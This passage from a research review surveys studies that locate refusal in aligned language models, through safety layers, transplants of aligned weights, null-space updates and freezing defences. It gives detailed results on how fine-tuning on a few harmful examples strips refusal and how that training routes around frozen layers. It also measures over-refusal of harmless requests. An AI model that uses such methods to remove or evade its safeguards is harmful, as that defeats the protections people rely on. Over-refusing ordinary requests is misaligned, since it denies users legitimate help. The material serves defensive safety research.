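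In all four aligned models that Li, Yao and colleagues studied, the two curves stay close together through the early layers and separate in the middle layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the analysis and reports the same separation in every aligned model it covers. The base models do not show this separation, though Li, Yao and colleagues could check only three of their four models because Microsoft has not released a base version of Phi-3.

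Harmful prompts also differ from ordinary ones in subject and vocabulary. If that alone caused the gap, the base models would have it too. They don't, so something in the training between base and aligned model must produce it, though this could be instruction training as well as safety training.

A base model may have information about harm even when this method shows no gap. Suppose harmful prompts shifted the vector by a tenth of its length in one perpendicular direction. A simple classifier could detect the shift, but the cosine would fall only from 1 to 0.995. The method mainly detects large changes of direction, so the missing gap is compatible with the earlier finding that some refusal features already exist in base models.

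### Setting the edges of the band

Because the curves separate gradually, they give only a rough range of layers. To refine it, Li, Yao and colleagues used over-rejection, aligned models' tendency to refuse harmless questions that contain a dangerous-sounding word, such as how to kill a computer process. They multiplied all the weights in the range by a constant greater than 1, measured over-rejection, then extended the range by one layer and measured again. Over-rejection should rise if the new layer contributes to refusal and fall if it doesn't, because, they argue, such a layer dilutes the amplified safety weights. Multiplying by a constant below 1 made the models less safe.

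Baek lists the final bands in seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. Each model's total number of layers is added here for scale.

| Model | Safety layers | Layers in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 32 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 32 | 28% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 18 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 32 | 16% |

A band of this size is far larger than the 3% or less that pruning studies report, but the two results don't conflict. Li, Su and colleagues point out that the unit here is a complete layer, including its attention block and MLP. A safety band can therefore contain a small number of safety-critical weights along with many others.

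The scaling step is the weaker half of the method. Multiplying an aligned weight by α multiplies what pretraining put there as well as what alignment added:

αWA = αW0 + α(WA − W0)

Over-rejection could therefore rise because a layer is good at recognising words like "kill", an ability the model had before any safety training. Baek also notes that the study covers few models and relies on a private set of 721 prompts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, also describe safety layers but locate them by a different procedure, pruning. The layers they find in Llama-2-chat do not match this band.

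Li, Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned models with the band frozen, which tests its role in fine-tuning more directly. The cosine and scaling results alone show where an aligned model begins to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, but not whether the weights in those layers are enough to produce a refusal.

### Putting aligned weights into an unaligned model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) replaced some of an unaligned model's matrices with the corresponding matrices from an aligned version, then counted refusals. If the hybrid model refuses, the aligned matrices can produce refusal even when the rest of the network is unaligned.

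They used two pairs of models, each with an aligned model and a counterpart. The first pairs RealSafe-R1-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model it was trained from using about 15,000 safety examples. The second pairs saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-trained Llama model, with Llama-3.1-8B. From each of three sets of harmful requests, they kept up to 30 that the aligned model refused and the counterpart answered, so an ineffective transplant should score near 0 and a complete one near 30. They read every answer themselves.

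The table gives refusals out of 30. "RealSafe" and "Llama" stand for the two pairs.

| Aligned weights put in | RealSafe, AdvBench | RealSafe, TwinPrompt | RealSafe, SGXSTest | Llama, AdvBench | Llama, TwinPrompt | Llama, SGXSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All MLP matrices | 27 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 4 |
| First half of the layers | 10 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
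| Second half of the layers | 18 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Five middle layers | 11 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MLP matrices transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention matrices in every comparison. Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the RealSafe pair with 100 new prompts, chosen by the same rule, and the MLP hybrid refused 61 while the attention hybrid refused 8. They also found that the MLP matrices transferred more of RealSafe's mistaken refusals. Of 100 harmless requests that RealSafe refuses and its counterpart answers, the MLP hybrid refused 33 and the attention hybrid refused 2.

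The MLPs are much bigger than the attention matrices, with nearly seven times as many weights in the RealSafe architecture and about four times as many in the Llama architecture. If refusal were spread evenly over both kinds of weight, one would expect roughly the observed split of sixty-one refusals to eight. The result shows that most of the transferable refusal is in the MLPs, but not that an individual MLP weight matters more than an attention weight.

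### How special are layers 8 to 11?

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search. Starting from the unaligned model, they tried each aligned block in turn, kept the one that gave the most refusals, and repeated this until they had added every block. They ran one search for each model pair and prompt set, and all six picked layers 8 to 11 first. Those layers fall inside the bands that Li, Yao and colleagues found for both of their Llama models, whether layers are counted from 0 or 1.

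Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but the margins were small. In the RealSafe pair, they won by 10 refusals to 9 on AdvBench and by 7 to 6 on TwinPrompt. In the Llama pair, they won by 1 to 0 and by 2 to 1. Both SGXSTest searches began with a tie, which Zong and colleagues broke by counting safe answers that were not refusals. On the 100-prompt set, layers 8 to 11 gave 13 refusals and the runner-up, layers 20 to 23, gave 11. The same layers winning all six searches would be very unlikely by chance if the searches were independent, but each pair of models supplied three of them.

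The larger transplants also show that refusal in RealSafe draws on many layers besides 8 to 11, though those four may well be the best single block of MLPs in models of this size. On the 100-prompt set, transplanting the second half of RealSafe's layers produced 44 refusals, while the first half, which includes layers 8 to 11, produced only 24. Transplanting five layers from the start, the middle or the end produced 8 refusals each time. In the Llama pair, nearly all the effect came from the first half.

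The blocks' effects also depend on one another, in different ways in the two pairs. In the Llama pair, transplanting the eight MLP blocks one at a time produced 3 TwinPrompt refusals in total, while transplanting all eight together produced 21. Most of the 21 refusals therefore need several aligned blocks at once, as would happen if some blocks detected harm and others turned that into a refusal. In the RealSafe pair, transplanting the blocks one at a time produced 47 AdvBench refusals in total, while transplanting the full set produced only 27, so several blocks can each trigger a refusal of the same request.

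Zong and colleagues give more weight to another sign of interaction, that adding an aligned block sometimes lowers the number of refusals. This happened in five of the six searches, and the largest fall was from 24 to 19. Chance probably explains some of this. The models chose their words partly at random, and a search that keeps the best of several noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high. The final step has only one block left to add, so its score isn't inflated in this way. With 100 prompts, the fall at that step was from 64 to 61.

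### Reading a transplant as a reset

A hybrid made by putting aligned MLP matrices into an unaligned model is almost the same network as an aligned model whose attention matrices have been returned to their unaligned values. The match isn't exact because the hybrid's token embeddings, normalisation weights and output matrix are also unaligned. Zong and colleagues' results can therefore be read as estimates of how much refusal would survive a reset, though they don't present them this way.

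| Part returned to unaligned values | RealSafe, 100 prompts: refusals left | Llama, 30 AdvBench prompts: refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 61 | 17 |
| MLP matrices | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 44 | 0 |
| Second half of the layers | 24 | 10 |

Completely resetting the MLPs would remove nearly all of these refusals in both pairs. Resetting only the attention matrices would remove fewer, but RealSafe would still lose about four in ten. LoRA fine-tunes that adapt only attention could therefore still weaken refusal.

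None of these experiments returned layers 8 to 11 to their unaligned values while keeping everything else aligned, which would be the most direct test of safety layers. The existing transplants can't replace that test. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 alone produced at most 2 refusals out of 30, but resetting them could still break nearly every refusal if the blocks work as a chain. In the RealSafe pair, several blocks can trigger the same refusal, so resetting one might do very little.

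Swapping in weights from an unaligned counterpart also does not always reset them to their base-model values. In the RealSafe pair, the counterpart is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had already trained on answers from a larger reasoning model. Its weights are therefore not W0, but the swap isolates the safety step more cleanly than a comparison with the base model would. For the other pair, Zong and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B as the counterpart and describe the aligned model as a fine-tune of the instruct variant. If the counterpart is the plain base model, the swap changes instruction training as well as safety training, and some of the hybrids' low scores may come from handling conversation badly.

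Two model pairs of 7 and 8 billion parameters are limited evidence for a general claim about depth. The prompt selection limits it further by excluding every harmful request that both models refuse.

### What safety training adds to an MLP matrix

Swapping a weight back to its base value undoes its whole update, while fine-tuning might undo only part of it. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined the steps between no update and the full update, as well as what the update does to an input. They needed the weights from just before and just after safety training, which developers rarely release, so they trained their own small transformer with six layers and about three million weights.

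Its language is artificial. Each input combines tokens that name a task with tokens that the task applies to, in imitation of requests such as "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb". Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, since someone may ask for the history of bombs quite innocently. The model first learned to carry out the tasks. Safety training then taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a special "null" token, which plays the role of a refusal. Jain and colleagues did this with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method, and studied the difference

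ΔW = W_ST − W_IT

where W_IT is a matrix after instruction training and W_ST is the same matrix after safety training. They concentrated on the first MLP matrix in the last two layers.

A matrix can only produce certain outputs. The vectors it can produce form its column space, and the directions perpendicular to all of them form the null space of its transpose. Jain and colleagues found that ΔW writes mostly into this null space, in directions that the old matrix could not reach. They also found that ΔW responds strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. For an input vector a, the new output is

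W_ST a = W_IT a + ΔW a

If *a* comes from a safe request, the last term is close to zero and the layer behaves as before. If it comes from an unsafe one, the output gains a new component that later computation can use to produce the null token. The paper describes this as projecting unsafe inputs into a null space, though the layer does not output zero.

Part of the null-space result follows from the shape of the matrix. The matrix maps 192 numbers to 768, so at least 576 of the 768 output dimensions are unreachable, and a random direction would have about 87% of its length in the null space. However, Jain and colleagues used ordinary instruction fine-tuning as a control, and a smaller share of its update fell in the null space than with safety training.

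They found a similar pattern in the difference between Llama-2 7B and its chat version. Meta has not released a version with instruction training alone, so this comparison can't show which kind of training caused the changes in the null space.

In the small model, the effect of ΔW on unsafe inputs depended on only a few input directions. If that holds in full-sized models, a LoRA update could undo most of the effect despite being low-rank.

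### Moving partway back

Jain and colleagues then varied how much of the update the model received:

W(α) = W_IT + αΔW

At α = 1 this is the safety-trained model, and at α = 0 it is the model before safety training. The reset coefficient is 1 − α when measured against W_IT instead of W0. As α rose, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart, while the model's behaviour on safe inputs stayed essentially the same.

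A full reset removes refusal by construction here, because α = 0 restores the earlier model. The intermediate values are more informative because they show that, as α decreases toward 0, the separation that refusal depends on weakens while the model keeps its other abilities. Someone who tested only ordinary tasks would not notice the change.

Supervised fine-tuning gave the weakest protection. On inputs that combined a safe task with an unsafe one, the resulting model still followed the instructions with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 31.5% after DPO. Scaling the update beyond its original size, by raising α above 1, made the supervised model more resistant to such attacks and preserved its performance on safe inputs.

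Resetting the weights along ΔW is thus enough to remove refusal in this small model, but refusal can also fail with ΔW intact. Jain and colleagues found that successful attacks produced activations much like those of safe inputs. ΔW had little effect on these activations, so the model complied even though every weight was at its aligned value. Fine-tuning could similarly bypass ΔW on ordinary harmful requests by changing earlier layers so that their activations no longer trigger it.

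### Why Panacea points to other layers

A defence called Panacea gives yet another picture of which layers matter. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, add a small change to the weights after fine-tuning, which they choose to make harmful answers less likely. If h(w) is the model's loss on a set of harmful answers, the change is

ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

The gradient ∇h(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ρ sets the length of the step. Wang and colleagues added up the absolute size of this change in each layer and used the total to measure the layer's importance for safety.

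| Source | What it measures | Model | Layers that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yao and colleagues | Where harmful and ordinary prompts diverge, refined by over-rejection | Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 of 32 |
| Zong and colleagues | Refusals gained from aligned MLP blocks | RealSafe and Llama pairs | 8–11 of 28 and of 32 |
| Jain and colleagues | Distance between safe and unsafe activations | Small synthetic model, Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models | Later layers |
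| Wang and colleagues | Size of the change that makes harmful answers less likely | Llama2-7B | Early layers |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | Gemma2-9B | Middle and final layers |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | Qwen2-7B | Rising to the last layers |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Li, Yao and colleagues look for the depth at which a difference appears. Jain and colleagues measure how large the difference is. Since every layer adds to the running vector, a difference that starts in the middle can keep growing until the end. Panacea's gradient measures how sensitive the harmful answers are to a small change in each layer. A change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so it can have a large effect even if that layer has little to do with refusal.

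The gradient also can't be used to tell a model that refuses from one that has merely become worse at giving the harmful answer. Wang and colleagues found that adding random noise to all the weights also lowered the rate of harmful answers, but made the model much less accurate on the task it had just learned. The layers that Panacea changes most are good places to disrupt harmful answers, but they may not be where safety training stored refusal.

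The models also differ, even where their names are similar. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues started with the pretrained Llama2-7B, not Meta's chat model, and aligned it themselves with 5,000 examples. They then fine-tuned it on maths problems mixed with 10% harmful data and optimised the change during that fine-tuning. Li, Yao and colleagues studied the chat model before any further training.

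Panacea measures how sensitive each layer is to change, and a layer can be sensitive without having changed. The two results for Llama-2 therefore don't show that fine-tuning damages the early layers and bypasses refusal in the middle ones. The transplants show that aligned MLP weights can carry much of a model's refusal into an unaligned network, but Zong and colleagues never fine-tuned either of their aligned models to remove refusal. Their refusal counts can't be used to tell whether fine-tuning resets layers 8 to 11, overwrites them or bypasses them.

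## Freezing experiments: does protecting these parameters keep refusal intact

Freezing a weight means holding it at its aligned value while fine-tuning changes the others. If refusal still falls, the drop did not require resetting or overwriting the frozen weights.

A freezing experiment does not show what fine-tuning does when it can change every weight. In the toy model from earlier, the output is r(p + q)x, the aligned values are p = 0, q = 1 and r = 3, and the safety-critical weights are p and q. Suppose the training examples require an output of 6 at x = 1, where the aligned model gives 3. With p and q frozen, r has to double to 6, which is a bypass. With all three weights free, the output is at first three times as sensitive to p or q as to r. Training in very small gradient steps ends near p = 0.44, q = 1.44 and r = 3.20. Most of that change is in the safety-critical weights, and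 p has gone 44% of the way back to its base value. The same examples produce a bypass when p and q are frozen, and mainly a mixture of reset and overwrite when all three weights are free.

If a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning with its safety-critical weights frozen, it may simply have learned less because fewer weights could change. Researchers should therefore confirm that it learned the fine-tuning task. They should also freeze an equal number of other weights to see whether the choice of weights mattered. If the model learned the task and refusal survives only when the safety-critical weights are frozen, the loss of refusal depended on changing those weights. This result would not show whether fine-tuning returns the weights to their base-model values or moves them to new ones, because freezing prevents both.

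### Freezing the top-ranked weights

Wei and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat by safety score, froze the highest-scoring share and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table shows attack success on plain AdvBench requests, where any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success.

| Training examples | Nothing frozen | 9.6% of weights frozen | 19% frozen | 29% frozen | 48% frozen | 67% frozen |
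|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 52% | 40% | 38% | 34% | 23% |
| 50 | 91% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| 100 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 89% |

The smallest freeze covered the top 10% of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices. If Wei and colleagues ranked the weights as they had for pruning, that 10% includes all of the 2.41% whose removal broke refusal. Freezing those weights made no measurable difference at any number of fine-tuning examples tested. Even with two thirds of the model frozen, fine-tuning on a hundred examples raised attack success to 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

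The table shows that fine-tuning can weaken refusal without resetting the weights that pruning ranks highest. Fine-tuning could still have reset other weights, even in the 67% run, because pruning scores miss weights that safety training moved close to zero, and those weights stayed trainable.

The table also has no run with randomly chosen weights frozen, so the improvement at ten examples, from 53% to 23%, could come from slower learning in general. The damage from fine-tuning is surprisingly large, too. Li and Kim also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and searched its AdvBench answers for refusal phrases, but they measured an attack success rate of only 5.3%, so the two teams tested freezing against very different amounts of damage.

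### Experiments in which freezing helped

Li and Kim froze two different sets of whole units. The first set contained the safety-critical units, which are just over 1% of the total, and the top 6% of the complex units, which serve both safety and general ability. The second contained the safety-critical units and all the complex ones, about 72% of the units in Llama-2. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness score on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

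| Model and training data | Before | Nothing frozen | Safety-critical and 6% of complex units frozen | Safety-critical and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

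In Llama-2, the smaller freeze prevented 44% to 56% of the increase. In Llama-3, it prevented only about a fifth to a quarter, and those runs are harder to interpret because Li and Kim froze the first 12 transformer blocks due to limited computing power. They doubled the training passes for the frozen models, which brought the training loss at least as low as in ordinary fine-tuning, so weaker learning probably doesn't explain why the increase was smaller.

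They compared their method with LoRA and two other techniques that train few parameters, not with freezing a random set of the same size. All three techniques damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did. They conclude that the choice of units matters, not just the number of trainable parameters. The comparison is a weak control because a LoRA update can change every entry of the matrices it adapts, including the safety-critical ones.

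Qi, Wu and colleagues used a better control when testing Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA). SPA trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores, meaning the least estimated effect on safety, and freezes the other 90%. The comparison runs trained either a random 10% or a 10% chosen with RSN-Tune, a method from Zhao and colleagues that keeps safety neurons separate from the neurons behind general ability. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 15.0%.

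| Weights trained | News classification | Medical questions | GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 25.4% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| 10% chosen by RSN-Tune | 23.9% | 22.8% | 24.6% |
| Lowest 10% by ESI | 15.8% | 16.1% | 15.6% |

Models trained with each of the three methods learned the tasks about equally well. Maths accuracy, for example, rose from 71.1% to 78.0% with SPA and to 77.8% with random selection. The pattern was the same in two Qwen2.5 models. Across the three models, SPA raised attack success by at most 1.1 points on HarmBench and 2.0 on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. These increases are small but slightly above the 1% limit given in the paper's abstract.

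The random runs trained a random 10% of the weights, which left about 90% of any safety-critical set frozen. Attack success still rose by around ten points, so freezing most of the safety-critical weights was not enough in these runs. SPA froze every weight with even a moderate estimated effect on safety, and its success does not show that freezing only the top 1% or 3% would work.

After locating the band of safety layers, Li, Yao and colleagues proposed safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), which freezes that band and trains all the other layers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPPFT largely preserved refusal in the original tests, where full fine-tuning destroyed it. Those tests used ordinary instructions and "backdoor" data, which teach a model to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They did not include direct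 training on harmful requests and answers.

### Finding the layers at which refusal recovers

Lee and colleagues ran that missing test and a broader set of freezing experiments on six aligned models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B-DPO, the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. They trained each model on 5 to 100 harmful examples, using rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices, and repeated each setting three times. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was fluent and opened with a recognised refusal phrase, and used a separate model, Llama-Guard, to classify whether it was unsafe.

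They first checked whether the damaged models could still distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones by training a linear classifier on an aligned model's activations and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned version. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random ordinary one, was between 0.750 and 0.995 after training on 100 harmful examples. In 67 of 72 measurements, it beat the score of about 0.84 from a classifier that used only the words in the prompts.

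This surviving separation is consistent with either a reset or a bypass, in which harm detection stays intact and only the refusal step breaks. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on three base models and got scores of 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for their aligned versions. A complete reset would therefore leave the prompts almost as easy to separate.

The classifier's original cut-off performed much worse than its ranking. Accuracy at that cut-off was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 measurements, because fine-tuning had shifted all the prompts' scores relative to it. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the activations considerably, even though harmful prompts still tended to score higher.

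To find where refusal could recover, Lee and colleagues ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the aligned model's, at every position and every step of the answer. This is equivalent to using aligned weights up to that layer and fine-tuned weights above it. They then recorded the shallowest layer at which the replacement restored at least half of the refusals it restored at the last layer.

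In the main runs on Llama-3.1-8B (layers numbered from 0), refusal recovered within three layers. The hybrid refused at most 5% of requests when the aligned part ended at layer 12 and between 77% and 91% when it ended at layer 15. Across the six models, the recovery layer ranged from just under halfway through the network in Tulu to about 80% of the way through in Yi. It was deeper after fine-tuning on 100 examples than after fine-tuning on the smallest number that broke refusal. Inserting the aligned model's activations from an ordinary prompt restored at most 10% of refusals on Llama, so the recovery was not a side effect of disturbing the model.

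### Freezing everything up to the recovery layer

If refusal is lost because of damage below the recovery layer, freezing those layers might preserve it. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to about that depth and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. As a control, they instead froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. Each range below covers three runs.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal after, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, control |
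|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

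Refusal fell to almost nothing in all six models. Training the remaining attention matrices was enough to remove it, even in Yi, where only eight layers could change. Full fine-tuning gave the same result on Llama-3.1-8B, so LoRA's low rank was not the cause.

The freeze did reduce harm, especially in OLMo-2-13B, where the share of unsafe answers fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. The control freeze had almost no such effect in most models. Across the six models, the share of answers that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Nearly all of these answers were fluent, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. For instance, when asked for a program to steal company data, one model repeated the request and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical". A reader would probably call that a refusal, so the near-zero refusal figures overstate how much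 safety the frozen models lost. In five of the six models, however, most answers were still unsafe.

Lee and colleagues then tested SPPFT's published safety-layer bands with full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Before training, the four models refused at least 93% of requests. With the bands frozen, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused at most 1% afterwards, Phi-3-mini at most 5%, Llama-2-7b-chat at most 10% and gemma-2b-it between 12% and 19%. In each model, freezing an equally wide band higher in the network preserved refusal about as well. In gemma, freezing the higher band left refusal at 4% to 15% and did better than freezing the published band in one of the three runs.

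### Where the damage moves

Lee and colleagues froze different numbers of layers in the Llama models, starting from the bottom of the network. When they repeated the recovery test on these models, the recovery layer had moved.

| Layers frozen in Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery layer in the three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | About 29 or 30 |
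| 0–27 | 30 or later |

Some shift in the recovery layer is unavoidable, because the frozen layers are identical in the two models and replacing activations there changes nothing. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, recovery could occur as early as layer 18. It occurred about ten layers above that, so training had disabled refusal at a different place. In the other five models the shift was smaller, with recovery two to nine layers above the last frozen layer.

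A test in the opposite direction on Llama supports the idea that freezing layers 0 to 17 moves the damage to later layers. Lee and colleagues took late-layer activations from a model trained with those layers frozen and inserted them into the aligned model, which then stopped refusing entirely. When the activations came from a model trained on benign data, the refusal rate stayed at 70% to 85%.

Fine-tuning could work around the frozen layers, but it had to change the remaining ones more. With layers 0 to 27 frozen, the total update was 0.55 times as large as in unrestricted fine-tuning, while the average change per trainable matrix was 1.57 times as large.

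A bypass can fail, however, if too little of the network is trainable. When Lee and colleagues left only the last layer trainable, refusal fell to 11% or less in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, but stayed at 66% to 73% in OLMo-2-7B and 90% to 96% in OLMo-2-13B. With two trainable layers, refusal was 33% to 50% in OLMo-2-7B and 71% to 78% in OLMo-2-13B.

Loss of refusal did not always lead to harmful answers, either. After training on its last layer alone, Qwen's refusal phrases mostly disappeared and it refused at most 10% of requests, but at most 3% of its answers were unsafe.

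### Dose, data and the choice of weights

Freezing preserved refusal well in some models when there were very few harmful examples. Training on five examples cut refusal in Llama-3.1-8B to 5% or less, but with layers 0 to 17 frozen it stayed at 91% to 96%. The control freeze left it at 16% to 24%, so the position of the frozen layers made most of the difference. Llama's protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. With freezing, OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all its refusals at 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept some. In Yi, the control freeze protected refusal almost as well, so that result is weak evidence that position matters. OLMo-2-13B kept refusing after training on five or ten examples even without freezing.

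The same limit appeared when harmful examples were mixed into ordinary training data. When 5 of every 100 examples were harmful, the frozen Llama model refused 74% to 92% of requests, compared with at most 10% when nothing was frozen, and it still learned its task. When 15 of every 100 were harmful, the frozen model refused 8% to 14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but can't stop an attacker, who can choose how many to include.

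The table below lists selected results from the four groups. Lee and colleagues measured attack success as the share of requests that received no coherent refusal, while Qi, Wu and colleagues used a judge that counts only full compliance.

| Experiment | What was frozen | Training data | Attack success without the targeted freeze | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-2 | 67% of weights | 10 Alpaca examples | 53% | 23% |
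| Wei and colleagues, Llama-2 | 67% of weights | 100 Alpaca examples | 94% | 89% |
| Li and Kim, Llama-2 | Safety-critical and complex units | Alpaca | 5% | 2% |
| Li and Kim, Llama-3 | Safety-critical and complex units | Dolly | 61% | 41% |
| Qi, Wu and colleagues, Llama-3 | 90% of weights | News classification | 25% (random 90% frozen) | 16% |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1 | 18 of 32 layers | 5 harmful examples | 95–100% | 4–9% |
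| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1 | 18 of 32 layers | 100 harmful examples | 100% | 99–100% |

The type of data explains part of the conflict. Freezing worked most clearly on benign tasks, whose examples do not reward harmful compliance. If the frozen weights block one way of answering harmful requests, training on harmful examples pushes the model to learn another, while training on a benign task creates little such pressure. But data type can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues' freeze failed on Alpaca, which is also benign.

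Dose fits more of the results, if it means how hard training pushes the model towards compliance rather than the number of examples. In both Wei and colleagues' and Lee and colleagues' experiments, the same freeze worked better with few examples than with a hundred. Li and Kim's Alpaca runs raised attack success by only about five points when nothing was frozen, so they were a much easier test of freezing than Wei and colleagues' experiment. The damage done without freezing does not perfectly predict whether freezing will work, since five harmful examples almost eliminated refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and freezing still prevented that loss. Five examples may have been enough to remove refusal in the easiest way, by changing the protected parameters, but too few to remove it by changing others.

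The choice of weights also matters, since SPA did better than random selection. Wei and colleagues froze weights spread across every matrix, leaving some trainable weights in each row, while Lee and colleagues froze whole layers. Nobody has yet frozen the same sets of weights under both benign and harmful data at several doses, with random sets for comparison, so the effects of dose and of the choice of weights can't yet be fully separated.

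### Removing the main directions of the update

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair models after fine-tuning. After short LoRA runs on the attention matrices, they used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of each matrix's update by size, then deleted the top two. In the four models they tested, refusal returned to between 76% and 100%. Deleting two random directions never brought it above 26%, though those directions also accounted for less of the update.

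In these runs, the loss of refusal depended on only two directions per matrix, though in Llama-3.1-8B those two made up about two thirds of the update's squared size. This doesn't identify the mechanism, since a reset, an overwrite and a bypass could each be low-rank. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapting the MLP matrices as well lowered recovery from 99% to 74% of the original refusal rate, and longer training lowered it to 35%. Attackers can defeat either freezing or this repair if they know about it. A warning test based on the shape of the update caught only 3 of the 14 cases in which the repair failed.

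In a related experiment that bears more directly on resets, Lee and colleagues filtered Llama's fine-tuning update through its alignment update, WA − W0, keeping mainly the part along the alignment update's strongest output directions. This reduced the fine-tuning update to 8% to 17% of its original size, and the model again refused 80% to 96% of requests. When they instead shrank the whole update to the same size, the model refused 28% to 78%.

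The part of the fine-tuning update that this filter kept did less damage to refusal than an equally large piece of the whole update. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning removed refusal by reversing the strongest directions of the alignment update, because the filter should then have kept much of the damage. Fine-tuning could still have removed refusal by reversing weaker directions, which the filter mostly deletes. The strongest directions might come from learning to follow instructions, with refusal depending on smaller changes.

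### What happens when nothing is frozen

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples easily bypassed the frozen layers in most of the models Lee and colleagues tested. Their unfrozen runs suggest that fine-tuning may not normally work this way, at least for the layers they froze. When they froze only layers 0 to 5 in Llama, the recovery layer stayed at 15, although training could have used later layers. It moved far up the network only when they froze layer 15 too. Training therefore seems to use the last layers only when the middle ones are frozen.

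By contrast, the unfrozen runs suggest that fine-tuning bypasses the narrower band of safety layers, 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B has the same number of layers, and a hybrid with aligned weights through layer 12 and fine-tuned weights above it still refused almost nothing. If the band is in the same place in both models, restoring it would not have restored refusal. Fine-tuning may also have changed the band, but the changes above it were enough to remove nearly all refusals.

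The default runs in effect froze every MLP weight at its aligned value, because LoRA adapted only the attention matrices. Refusal still fell to 6% or less in all six models after 100 harmful examples, so removing refusal does not require resetting the MLP weights. In Zong and colleagues' swaps, more than half of the refusals survived when all the attention matrices had unaligned values. If the same is true of the models here, fine-tuning must have done more to the attention matrices than reset them. The swaps used different models, so this is only suggestive.

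The direction in which unrestricted fine-tuning moves the weights that matter for refusal is still unknown. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 13 to 15 make the difference between failure and recovery, and fine-tuning could have moved them towards their base values or somewhere else. Anyone who repeats the training would have the base, aligned and fine-tuned weights, and could measure the reset coefficient in those layers directly.

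## Comparing the fine-tuning update with the alignment update

When a model's base (W0), aligned (WA) and fine-tuned (WF) weights are all available, subtraction shows which way fine-tuning moved each weight. If fine-tuning returns the safety-critical weights to their base values, the fine-tuning update, WF − WA, should point in the opposite direction to the alignment update, WA − W0, on those weights.

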